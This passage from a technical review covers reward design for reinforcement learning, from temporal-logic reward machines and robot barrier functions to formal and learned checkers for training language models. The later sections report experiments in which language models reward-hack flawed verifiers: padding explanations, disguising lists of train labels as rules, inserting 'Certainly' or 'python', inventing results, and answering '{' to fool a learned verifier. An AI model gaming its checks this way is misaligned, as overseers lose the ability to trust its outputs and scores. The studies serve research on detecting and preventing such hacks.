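*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) examines whether a translation can avoid such a threshold, and first shows that rewards without memory are not enough. Its example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can keep driving on the road or make a trip to the station and back. A reward without memory depends only on the current move, and the score is the average reward over an endless run. A car that visits the station once and then drives forever gets the same score as a car that only drives, because one visit does not change an infinite average. No choice of reward values can distinguish the two, even if the designers know everything about the environment.

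A reward machine solves this by counting visits. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a suitable machine exists for every formula in temporal logic, and that building it doesn't require knowing the environment's probabilities.

The construction must avoid introducing a new way to hack the reward. Suppose a robot must visit room 1 again and again, and can either move between rooms 0 and 1 or stay in room 0. Both rooms lie on a loop that satisfies the formula, so a simple machine might reward the robot for being in either one. The robot could then stay in room 0 forever and still receive the full reward. The paper's machine instead selects one loop, here from room 0 to room 1 and back, and stops rewarding the robot if it leaves that loop.

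This translation preserves the guarantee even for imperfectly trained policies. If a policy's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, its probability of satisfying the formula is also within 0.01 of the best possible. Most results in this area concern only the optimal policy.

But the machine can be very large if the designers don't know which transitions the environment allows. The machine must then record which transitions have occurred so far, and 30 possible transitions already give more than a billion combinations. If the designers do know, the machine is about as small as the automaton. The proof also assumes finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent.

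Learning is another obstacle. The paper gives an algorithm that solves a series of ordinary discounted problems with β ever closer to 1 and is certain to find an optimal policy eventually. However, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed amount of training, so designers can't know when to stop training.

Earlier work had already proved that a faithful translation is impossible with a fixed discount factor, which most reinforcement learning uses. "Always" gives every violation the same weight, but discounting makes distant violations count for almost nothing. For any discount factor, there is some environment with consequences so distant that the factor gives them too little weight, and designers can't choose a safe value without knowing the environment's probabilities.

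### Denser rewards, looser translations

Many engineers accept a looser translation in exchange for faster learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of temporal logic that scores how nearly a run satisfies a formula, from 0 to 1. The agent receives the current score as its reward at every step. In some environments, these agents learned faster or completed more of the task than agents with a pass-or-fail reward.

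Rewarding the agent at every step according to its score can favour a near miss over satisfying the formula. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent can reach a score of 0.9 after 5 steps or a score of 1 after 20 steps, but not both. The total reward is about 86 for the near miss and about 80 for full satisfaction, so the policy that maximises reward never satisfies the formula.

Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety formulas more strictly. After a violation, the agent receives zero or a fixed penalty at every remaining step, so a self-driving car that runs a red light can't make up for it later. But if the designers choose zero, the car keeps the reward it earned before the violation. The loss from running a red light then shrinks from nearly all of the car's reward at the start of the episode to almost none at the end.

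Changing to another formal language doesn't remove the need for such compromises. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies each can express. They compared full rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, so the order of the imperfect policies matters too. They found that temporal logic, reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two can't.

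Designers might need more than one of these languages. In another example from Hahn and colleagues, an office robot must deliver mail and coffee, and should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee doesn't get cold. A formula can require both deliveries, but the preference for the order is easier to state as a difference in reward. Under the method that ranks the formula above the reward, the robot can't skip a delivery to keep the coffee hot.

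## What barrier-function training of robots has shown

Engineers can put the same barrier function into a reward or a safety filter. Before training their humanoid, Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simpler task, in which a simulated disc-shaped robot had to cross a square room to a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. The positions of the start, goal and obstacles changed randomly every episode. The barrier function h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall.

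Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the robot. One had both a filter, which corrected unsafe actions before the robot carried them out, and a penalty for proposing such actions. The others had only the filter, only the penalty, or neither. They then tested each version in 1,000 random rooms. They also switched off the filter in the two versions that had trained with it and tested them again.

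### Success with and without the filter

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

While the filter was on, the penalty made almost no difference. The robot failed in 10 rooms with the penalty and 12 without it. When the filter was turned off, the number of failures depended almost entirely on the penalty. The robot trained with the filter alone failed in 613 rooms, compared with 486 for the robot trained with no protection. Alshiekh and colleagues had warned of this, because training gives a policy no incentive to learn what the filter does if the filter always corrects it.

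A penalty can therefore teach a policy most of what a filter enforces, but not all of it. The robots that relied on what they had learned from the penalty failed in about one room in thirteen, compared with one in a hundred for the robots with a working filter. (The filter corrected only for the nearest object, so a correction away from one obstacle could have pushed the robot towards another, which may explain some of the remaining failures.)

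Training with both the filter and the penalty, rather than the penalty alone, raised the unfiltered robot's success by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was larger when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, typically a fifth of its top speed. Tested without a filter, the robot trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of rooms, compared with 87.6% for the robot trained with only the penalty. With the filter on, success stayed at 99.0%. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which matters when training a real robot.

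### Certificate or just a bigger penalty?

The jump from 51.4% to 91.9% is weaker evidence for barrier rewards than it looks, because it depends on the reward that Yang and colleagues started from. The robot earned up to 20 points per step for getting closer to the goal. It lost 10 points for running out of time but only 1 for a collision, besides missing the points for any progress that the collision prevented. The barrier penalty had a weight of 100. If a proposed velocity missed the barrier condition by 0.5, the robot lost 50 points for the shortfall and another 63 for the distance between its proposal and the filter's correction.

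The robot without a barrier penalty therefore had a much weaker incentive to stay clear of obstacles. A fairer comparison would have used a hand-written reward that deducted 100 points for a collision, or one whose penalty grew as the robot approached an obstacle. The experiment included neither, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the certificate and how much from a large penalty that applied at every step.

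The same figures suggest that the penalised robot's remaining failures were not reward hacks. If its top speed was 1, going 0.5 faster towards the goal added at most 10 points per step, while breaking the barrier condition by 0.5 subtracted 113. Unsafe actions lowered its reward overall, so the robot probably failed in those rooms because it had not fully learned to maximise its reward.

### When a penalty taught less than crashing did

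*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) gave a less favourable result for penalties. It used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake moves through corridors and wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a shield calculated the risk that each corridor would soon lead to a collision and blocked the risky ones.

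One agent trained without a shield and another with one. Two more trained with shields that also deducted 100 points for every action they blocked. One of these shields was strict and blocked even slightly risky actions, while the other was lenient. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
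|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained without one won the most games and was the best at avoiding collisions. The penalty helped, but it did not make up for the experience that the shield had prevented. When tested with the shield, no agent lost a game through a collision, and how the agents had been trained made little difference.

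The penalty worked much better in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in Snake, perhaps because the set-ups differed. The unshielded snake lost 100 points whenever it lost a game, as much as it gained for winning, so it had a strong reason to learn from its crashes, whereas the unprotected robot lost 1 point. In Snake, the penalty was the same for every blocked action, however dangerous, while the robot's penalty grew with the size of the violation. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the Snake penalty was hard to learn from because it applied to actions that could lead to a collision later, and not to the actions that directly caused one.

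A barrier penalty may therefore work better than a weak penalty for crashing but worse than a strong one. This matters less for robots that learn in the real world, where crashes are expensive. But Yang and colleagues trained their humanoid in simulation, where it can crash as often as training requires.

### Walking robots

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, and its policy set target positions for its lower-body joints 50 times a second. Yang and colleagues trained the policy with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it on the real robot with no filter and no further training. When they commanded the robot to walk into obstacles, it located them with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets. It could not see the steps and had to judge them from its own body's movements. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs with steps 14 and 15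 cm high.

Yang and colleagues also compared two policies on steps 30 cm high. The robot climbed the steps with the policy trained with the barrier function, but caught its feet and stumbled with the policy trained without it. For stairs, the barrier function was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. They also changed the reward by hand for this task, making the foot's target height depend on the step ahead and penalising force on the swinging foot. Either change could help a robot clear a high step, so the barrier function may not deserve all the credit. The tests show that the method can work on hardware, but Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot, so it is unclear how reliable the method is.

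Other engineers have tried the simpler method of adding the whole barrier expression to the reward, although this can reward a robot for idling. They defined the safe set as the range of angles each joint could turn through. On a simulated humanoid, the best version used 49% as much energy as ordinary training to reach the same kinetic energy and learned 1.56 times as fast. A simulated four-legged robot used 78% as much energy. On the real four-legged robot, a policy trained this way for 2,500 episodes walked without falling, while an ordinary policy trained for 5,000 fell.

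These robots did not settle into idling, and the shape of the barrier function may help explain why. On the simulated humanoid, the nearly flat exponential function described earlier gave the best results. The quadratic function did no worse than ordinary training but didn't match the exponential one. In the pole-balancing task, where the middle of the range was also the goal, controllers trained with the quadratic function used 59% as much energy as those trained the ordinary way, compared with 79% for the exponential function. The engineers searched for the best parameters for the functions, just as designers tune a hand-written reward.

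The same engineers state that their method provides no safety guarantee and doesn't imply safety during training. They measured the simulated walkers' energy use and learning speed, but not how often a joint passed its limit, so these results are better evidence of efficient movement than of safety.

Kushwaha and Biron reach a similar conclusion about barrier rewards in general. They call these rewards a soft mechanism because robots can still violate the constraint, especially early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. The reward may not prevent violations if its weight is too low, and may make the robot too cautious if its weight is too high. On simple tasks such as pole balancing, they report violation rates of 1% to 10% for reward shaping and at or near zero for filters, though they warn that the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. They recommend barrier rewards for training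 and a filter for operation. That combination did best in the room-crossing test, but it beat the filter alone by only two rooms in a thousand.

### Is the certificate true of the robot?

A filter that never lets h fall below zero protects a robot only if h and the equations behind it describe that robot. For obstacle avoidance, Yang and colleagues treat the humanoid as a disc that can change its velocity instantly, but a real humanoid needs time to slow down and can fall over. Training can make up for some of this difference, though the proof doesn't cover what the policy learns. The penalty depends on the humanoid's velocity in a full physics simulation, so a policy that brakes too late loses reward.

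Another source of error, mentioned earlier, is that a robot holds each velocity for a whole time step, of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

h(now) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ · h(start) − μ / (αΔt).

Without the last term, this is the earlier bound for barrier functions, with ρ = 1 − αΔt. Here μ is the largest error one step can cause because the filter treats h as linear when it is curved. Each step adds an error of at most μ, and every later step multiplies that error by ρ, so the total never exceeds μ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = μ/(1 − ρ) = μ/(αΔt).

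Suppose a robot drives at up to 1 m/s inside a round room with a radius of 5 m. If it moves straight ahead along the curved wall for 0.01 seconds, it gets about 0.01 mm closer to the wall than the straight-line estimate predicts. With α = 1, the bound allows the robot to end up about 1 mm beyond the wall, or about 1 cm with steps of 0.1 seconds. For a robot that updates its actions often, this error is small compared with the others.

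However, the bound holds only under demanding assumptions. The robot must move at exactly the commanded velocity and stay within a bounded region. The barrier function must be smooth, but in the room-crossing task h has a kink wherever two obstacles are equally near. Most importantly, the controller must satisfy the barrier condition in every state. A filter ensures this, but a policy run without its filter may violate the condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the humanoid that Yang and colleagues ran on real hardware without the filter.

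Sensors add errors that the bound leaves out. If a camera places a pillar 10 cm too far away, a measured gap of 5 cm is really a collision. Kushwaha and Biron warn that noise, disturbances and unmodelled dynamics can break a guarantee or leave the filter with no permitted action. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy sensors are a reason to operate without a filter, because a policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations. Their experiments don't compare such a policy with a filter that has the same noisy sensors. When they disturbed the robot's movements instead, the filter did better than the policy on its own.

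### Learned barrier functions

Engineers can write a barrier function by hand for a gap or a joint angle, but for more complicated systems, many train a neural network to serve as h. The conditions must hold in every state, but training usually checks them only at sampled states, so the network can violate them between samples even if it meets them at every sample.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, obtained a barrier function from ordinary reinforcement learning. Their policy earned 1 point for every safe step, and the episode ended when the policy reached an unsafe state. Because they discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, a state from which the policy can stay safe forever is worth 100 points, while a state from which it must fail within ten steps is worth at most 9.6. A value function, which estimates the reward that will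 follow from each state, should therefore be much higher for safe states than for doomed ones. Subtracting a threshold, such as 50, turns the value function into a barrier function. Tan and colleagues prove that this works if the estimates are accurate enough.

In a pole-balancing experiment, a policy with a standard network kept the pole up for an average of 493 of a possible 500 steps, but the barrier conditions held in only 48% of sampled states. When the system instead acted at random, with the learned barrier function used to replace actions it classified as unsafe, episodes lasted about nine steps. A policy that balances well keeps the pole nearly upright, so its network gets little training data from the states where a barrier function is most needed.

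The policy's near-perfect score did not reveal that the certificate was false. Tan and colleagues fixed most of the problem by limiting the network's output to the range of possible values and training it directly on states they knew to be unsafe. The conditions then held in nearly all sampled states, but even the best function did not prevent every failure. They say this is because samples provide only statistical evidence.

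Engineers can also train a learned function on the states where it fails. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) use the worst states that a search can find. They also learn how the robot moves, by training a model that predicts a range of possible next states, and require h to stay at or above zero for the worst state in that range. The robot starts with a safe policy that earns little reward and collects data only where the certificate allows, and training gradually enlarges the certified region.

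In Luo and Ma's simulated tasks with two to four state variables, this method caused no safety violations during training. Earlier methods caused hundreds of violations before reaching decent rewards. Luo and Ma say their method does not formally guarantee safety. The search can miss a bad state, and the true next state can fall outside the predicted range.

### Searching for counterexamples

To get a proof, engineers can use counterexample-guided verification. They train a network on sampled states, then run a verifier that searches the whole region for a state that violates the barrier conditions. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid barrier function for the equations they gave the verifier. The cycle can go on indefinitely, because fixing one violation may cause another.

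The verifier is usually the slowest part. Many projects use general-purpose solvers that work with the exact non-linear equations and become very slow as networks grow. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the exact equations with linear upper and lower bounds. They divide the possible states into small regions and bound the network, its slope and the robot's dynamics in each one. These bounds can prove that the conditions hold throughout a region or fail somewhere in it. If the bounds are too loose to prove either, the software splits the region and checks the smaller regions.

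On one benchmark this cut the time from 635 seconds to 1.7. It also verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while the general-purpose solver timed out. But the time needed depends heavily on the problem. Vertovec and colleagues needed 36 minutes and about three million regions for another benchmark, even though its network had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

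In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) eliminate the cycle by training on whole regions instead of single states. For each region, their software calculates a guaranteed range for the network's output, and the training loss measures how far the worst value in that range is from satisfying the conditions. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere, so training itself produces the proof.

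Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, and it succeeded from all ten random starting points on each. On a system with eight variables, it took 1 second on average. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample cycle, took 48 seconds and succeeded in only eight of its ten runs. However, they chose a suitable network for each system, and the choice mattered. On one system with four variables, a single-layer network always worked, while a deeper one succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs, depending on other settings.

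These systems are still far simpler than a humanoid. Kushwaha and Biron put the usual limit for counterexample-guided verification at 12 state variables. The joint positions and velocities in the G1's lower body make 24, not counting its balance or surroundings. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem with a barrier function that depends only on the robot's position relative to an obstacle, which is easy to check because it leaves out nearly everything else about the robot.

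Both of the newer verification methods also assume the robot's equations are correct, so a valid proof doesn't apply to a robot whose joints have more friction than the equations allow for.

### What the experiments did not measure

These experiments measured collisions, completed tasks, wins, falls and energy use, but none was designed to test for reward hacking. To detect it, researchers would need a task in which a robot can earn a high barrier reward without achieving the designers' real goal, and they would need to measure both throughout training.

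The room-crossing task left little opportunity for reward hacking. The simulator knew the exact gap between the robot and every obstacle, and the designers wanted only for the robot to reach the goal without a collision. The humanoid had more opportunities to do something its designers disliked, but Yang and colleagues report only a few demonstrations on the real robot. Luo and Ma tested the safety condition harder. In one of their tasks, the policy earned more for swinging a rod further but had to keep it below 90 degrees, so the highest rewards were next to the limit. But that limit was exactly what the designers cared about, so the task tested whether the policy would break the rule and not whether the rule was the right one.

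The energy measurements come closest to testing what happens to goals that a specification leaves out. The walking robots' rewards did not include energy use, yet it fell. This is good news for barrier rewards but not very surprising, because a robot that keeps its joints away from their limits tends to avoid wasteful, extreme movements. None of these experiments measured an omitted goal that competes with the reward, such as keeping the tray level in the earlier example of a robot carrying coffee.

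## How certificate rewards compare with tests, judges and learned models

To compare certificates with other rewards, researchers need a task where they can change only the checker and still know the true value of every output. Such tasks are rare. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds one from access policies, which are lists of rules that determine whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email.

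### A task with an exact score

Each request to the policy has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to compute the policy's decision for each. A language model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then picks out the features that the explanation cites.

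Suppose a policy blocks a request if an intern sends it and it contains credentials, and allows all others. For a blocked request, the role and the credentials guarantee the decision whatever the other eight features are, and neither does so alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set a minimal sufficient reason. An explanation's precision P is the share of its cited features that belong to such a reason, and its recall R is the share of the reason's features that it cites. Its true score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the role and the credentials scores 1. One that cites all ten features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33.

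After some supervised training, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 on policies it had not trained on. Arunkumar and colleagues then gave it 150 steps of reinforcement learning. With the exact score as the reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. In the other runs, they used a flawed score as the reward and the exact score only for measurement.

### A formal check that rewarded padding

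One of the flawed rewards measured only sufficiency, which is how nearly the cited features guarantee the decision. The cited features act as a certificate, and a program checks it exactly. But the specification doesn't penalise irrelevant features, just as "the output is in order" didn't rule out GenProg's empty list.

By the end of training, the model's explanations averaged 0.940 on the sufficiency check, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667 (0.639 in a repeat run). The model had learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation of a blocked email cited eight features, of which only three mattered. It scored 1.00 on the check, but its true score was 0.55. Rewarding recall alone also led to padding, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

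Another reward checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight attempts earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. The model's true score ended at 0.714, about where it began. The checker was always right about the decision, but it didn't measure the quality of the explanation.

Training with a language model as judge, by contrast, ended at 0.865, close to the 0.871 average of the two exact-reward runs. This is limited evidence about judges in general, because the judge, a Claude Haiku model, only had to list the features that a short text mentioned, and the exact formula turned that list into a score. Arunkumar and colleagues also did only one training run with the judge.

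### Selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues wanted to spot a dangerous checker before training on it. They took 60 requests and used templates to write several explanations of each. Some were faithful, some cited half of the relevant features, some cited every feature, and others cited only irrelevant features, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision. A checker's selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, it scores the worse one higher. Ties count as half an error.

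In the intern example, an explanation that cites only the role has a true score of 0.67, twice that of one citing all ten features. The sufficiency check ranks the longer explanation higher because only that one guarantees the decision. In training, reversals like this teach the model to prefer explanations with lower true scores.

The audit also records whether a checker's scores are, on average, too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The table gives the results for policies like those used in training.

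| Source of the reward | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.21 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.19 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.45 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.08 | Too low | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.19 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
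| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.35 | Too low | 0.641 |
| One rule missing from the policy | 0.07 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.04 | Too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | Too low | 0.865 |

The random misreadings did about as much damage as the sufficiency check. A 15% error rate per feature is severe, since with ten features it corrupts 80% of explanations. But these runs were not reward hacks, because the noisy checker's scores were low as well (0.52 and 0.35 at the end of the two runs with 15% noise), so designers would have known that something was wrong. They could not have seen the problem from the sufficiency check's scores.

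Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true score lost relative to training on the exact reward. The predicted damage is the selection error times the share of steps in which the attempts earned different rewards, times 1.81 for optimistic checkers or 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, this gives 0.21 × 0.55 × 1.81 ≈ 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20. Because the formula was fitted to these same runs, a close match is not surprising.

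### What did not replicate

The formula failed its first real test when Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training software and ran it on different hardware. It predicted damage of 0.31 from the sufficiency check, but they measured 0.08. Across ten such comparisons, some with a different model, the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 originally. They found that neither the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision nor the length of training explained the difference.

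The direction of the effect was more consistent. The sufficiency check did some damage in all ten comparisons, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. Models trained on the sufficiency check again cited more features than models trained on the exact score. Optimistic checkers still did more damage for a given selection error, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

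Training on real access policies was inconclusive. Arunkumar and colleagues converted 14 public policies into the same form, but most decisions depended on only one or two features, so even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. None of the flawed checkers did measurable damage. The researchers also tested the model that had learned to pad, using five of these policies. It had the highest average score of the six models compared, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. On these policies, the formula for the exact score barely penalised padding. The score is exact only in that it correctly computes the formula its designers chose, and that formula can be a poor measure of how good an explanation is.

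### Lists that passed as rules

A second experiment shows how a stronger specification can prevent a hack. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explained the labels. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker ran the rule on the same trains and compared the results with the labels.

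Some models listed the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Others made the list look like a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", where each car belongs to only one train. The checker accepted both because both did reproduce the labels.

Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming every train and car without changing colours or other attributes. The red-car rule still works after renaming, but a list of trains fails because it uses names that no longer exist. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check and failed after renaming, including 184 on the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest, while GPT-5 gave four.

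None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues class as not trained with verifiable rewards produced a list. However, they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open models known to have been trained with verifiable rewards produced no lists either. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renaming check. With the original check as the reward, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

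Both checkers are formal, since each runs a logic program and gives an exact verdict. The renaming check worked better because it tests something closer to what the designers meant by a rule. A model could still game it by listing each eastbound train's particular combination of colours and lengths, which renaming does not change. The trained model did not appear to find this exploit in 500 steps, perhaps because it takes much more work than copying names.

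### Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting

A sound proof checker errs only by rejecting correct programs. This is an advantage only if wrong acceptances (false positives) harm training more than wrong rejections (false negatives). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got right after training.

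| Error added to the checker | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
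| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did limited damage, because a model can't learn to cause them. A checker that rejected a particular format also did little harm, since the models learned to avoid that format. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving, while the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

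The last three errors were harmful because the models could learn to trigger them. Responses that opened with "Certainly" tended to contain sound arithmetic, so the models kept that arithmetic but stopped improving once every response earned the reward. Responses containing "python" tended to include code the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result, so rewarding that word taught the models to make up answers.

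How often a checker is wrong before training doesn't predict how much it will harm the model. Egashira and colleagues changed a checker so that it accepted inexact answers only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. In another test, the same flawed checker did no harm to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, because that model never wrote "python" during training.

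When errors are random, it is less clear which kind is worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a programming experiment in which false positives did slightly more harm. The model scored 20.8 with a clean checker. With equally informative noisy checkers, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics that found the reverse.

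Training can survive a surprising amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for every attempt at a problem. If this happens with probability p, the model learns the right lesson with probability 1 − p and the opposite one with probability p, so on average it keeps 1 − 2p of the signal. At p = 0.2 that is 60%, and the final score was within about one percentage point of the 89% reached with clean tests. (Their uncertainty allows for a somewhat larger loss.)

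A certificate's wrongful rejections are therefore usually the safer kind of error, but they can still harm training. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects everything in some subject, the model can't learn that subject. This would happen if a verifier couldn't handle a certain kind of program, or if it needed annotations that were too hard for the model to write, as in Tan's run on the filtered Dafny tasks.

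### Answer keys, learned verifiers and proofs

The best comparison of a fixed rule with learned checkers comes from mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with known answers. Their rule-based checker compared the model's final answer with the answer key. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were right, but on average it rejected 14% of right answers, for example when the model wrote "3 hours" and the key had "180 minutes".

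To recover some of these, they had a small language model recheck every answer the rule rejected. The trained model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the small model as a verifier, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 steps of training with this verifier, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, which served as the reference, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

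No rule that compares an answer with the key would accept "{". Unlike a formal check, which can overrate only what its specification allows, a learned verifier can overrate text that has nothing to do with the task. Still, not every learned verifier failed. One trained to give its verdict without first writing out any reasoning stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

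Better judges are also harder to hack. Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 when trained with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the trained model then got worse while the judge's scores rose. They did one training run with each judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar difference on medical questions. During training with a strong judge, a panel of other models disagreed with 15% to 21% of the criteria that the judge newly counted as met, and the share didn't rise. With a weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

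Process reward models, like proof checkers, examine each step of an argument instead of the final answer, but their scoring is learned. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model trained on such scores alone fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics problems. In another, rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward the model had gained, so much of the gain came from wording. Lean's step-by-step feedback, which Kim and Yun used, doesn't depend on wording in this way.

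Very few experiments compare a proof-based reward with another reward on the same task. The closest one in Gupta and Joshi's survey rewarded a model's most common answer to a problem only if software could translate it into Lean and prove it. For one of the three models tested, this worked almost as well as a reward based on the answer key, with average scores on nine benchmarks of 35.40 and 35.56 respectively. But the proof step's precision was only 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it approved was wrong, probably because of translation errors. The rule-based checker in Huang and colleagues' study was wrong less than once in a hundred. For problems with a known numerical answer, comparing the model's answer with the known one was the more reliable check.

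### What can the policy reach?

These experiments suggest that whether a checker is formal matters less than whether it gives too high a score to something the policy can learn to do. The sufficiency check and the original check on the train rules were both exact, and models exploited both. The judge in the access-policy task was inexact but did no measurable harm. Making a check formal helps when it removes an exploitable error, as it does with the "{".

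A behaviour that works on only a few tasks can be hard to learn, even if the policy is able to produce it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that hacking increased when the same shortcut worked across many prompts, and that the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A gap in one programming problem's tests is of little use on the next problem, which may explain a puzzling result in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Weak tests raised a model's training reward by about eight points, but the share of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow over 800 steps, and the model did no worse on other problems.

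By the same reasoning, a clause missing from a single contract should damage the policy less than a contradiction in Lean's kernel, which the policy could exploit on every theorem. The danger is greater if many contracts share a weakness, such as accepting any non-negative number, because a policy can then learn one exploit that earns reward on all of them.

Most of this evidence comes from small models on narrow tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they used the same sums and the same artificial errors.

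More capable models can probably find more ways to exploit a reward. The small verifier that was useful as a second check in Huang and colleagues' experiment was easy to fool in direct tests, where it accepted about a quarter of wrong answers that came with an explanation. The model in training never exploited this weakness, and they suspect it wasn't capable enough to do so. In Arunkumar and colleagues' replication, the sufficiency check did almost no damage to a weak starting model (0.02), but it did more (0.09) after longer supervised training had improved that model.

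A more capable model also has less to gain from some hacks, because it can solve more tasks honestly. GPT-5 solved half of the 250 hardest train tasks honestly and listed answers on only one, while GPT-5 nano solved 3% and listed answers on 74%. The risk may therefore be greatest on tasks just beyond a model's ability. Designers who give a model harder theorems or programs as it improves will keep it working on such tasks.

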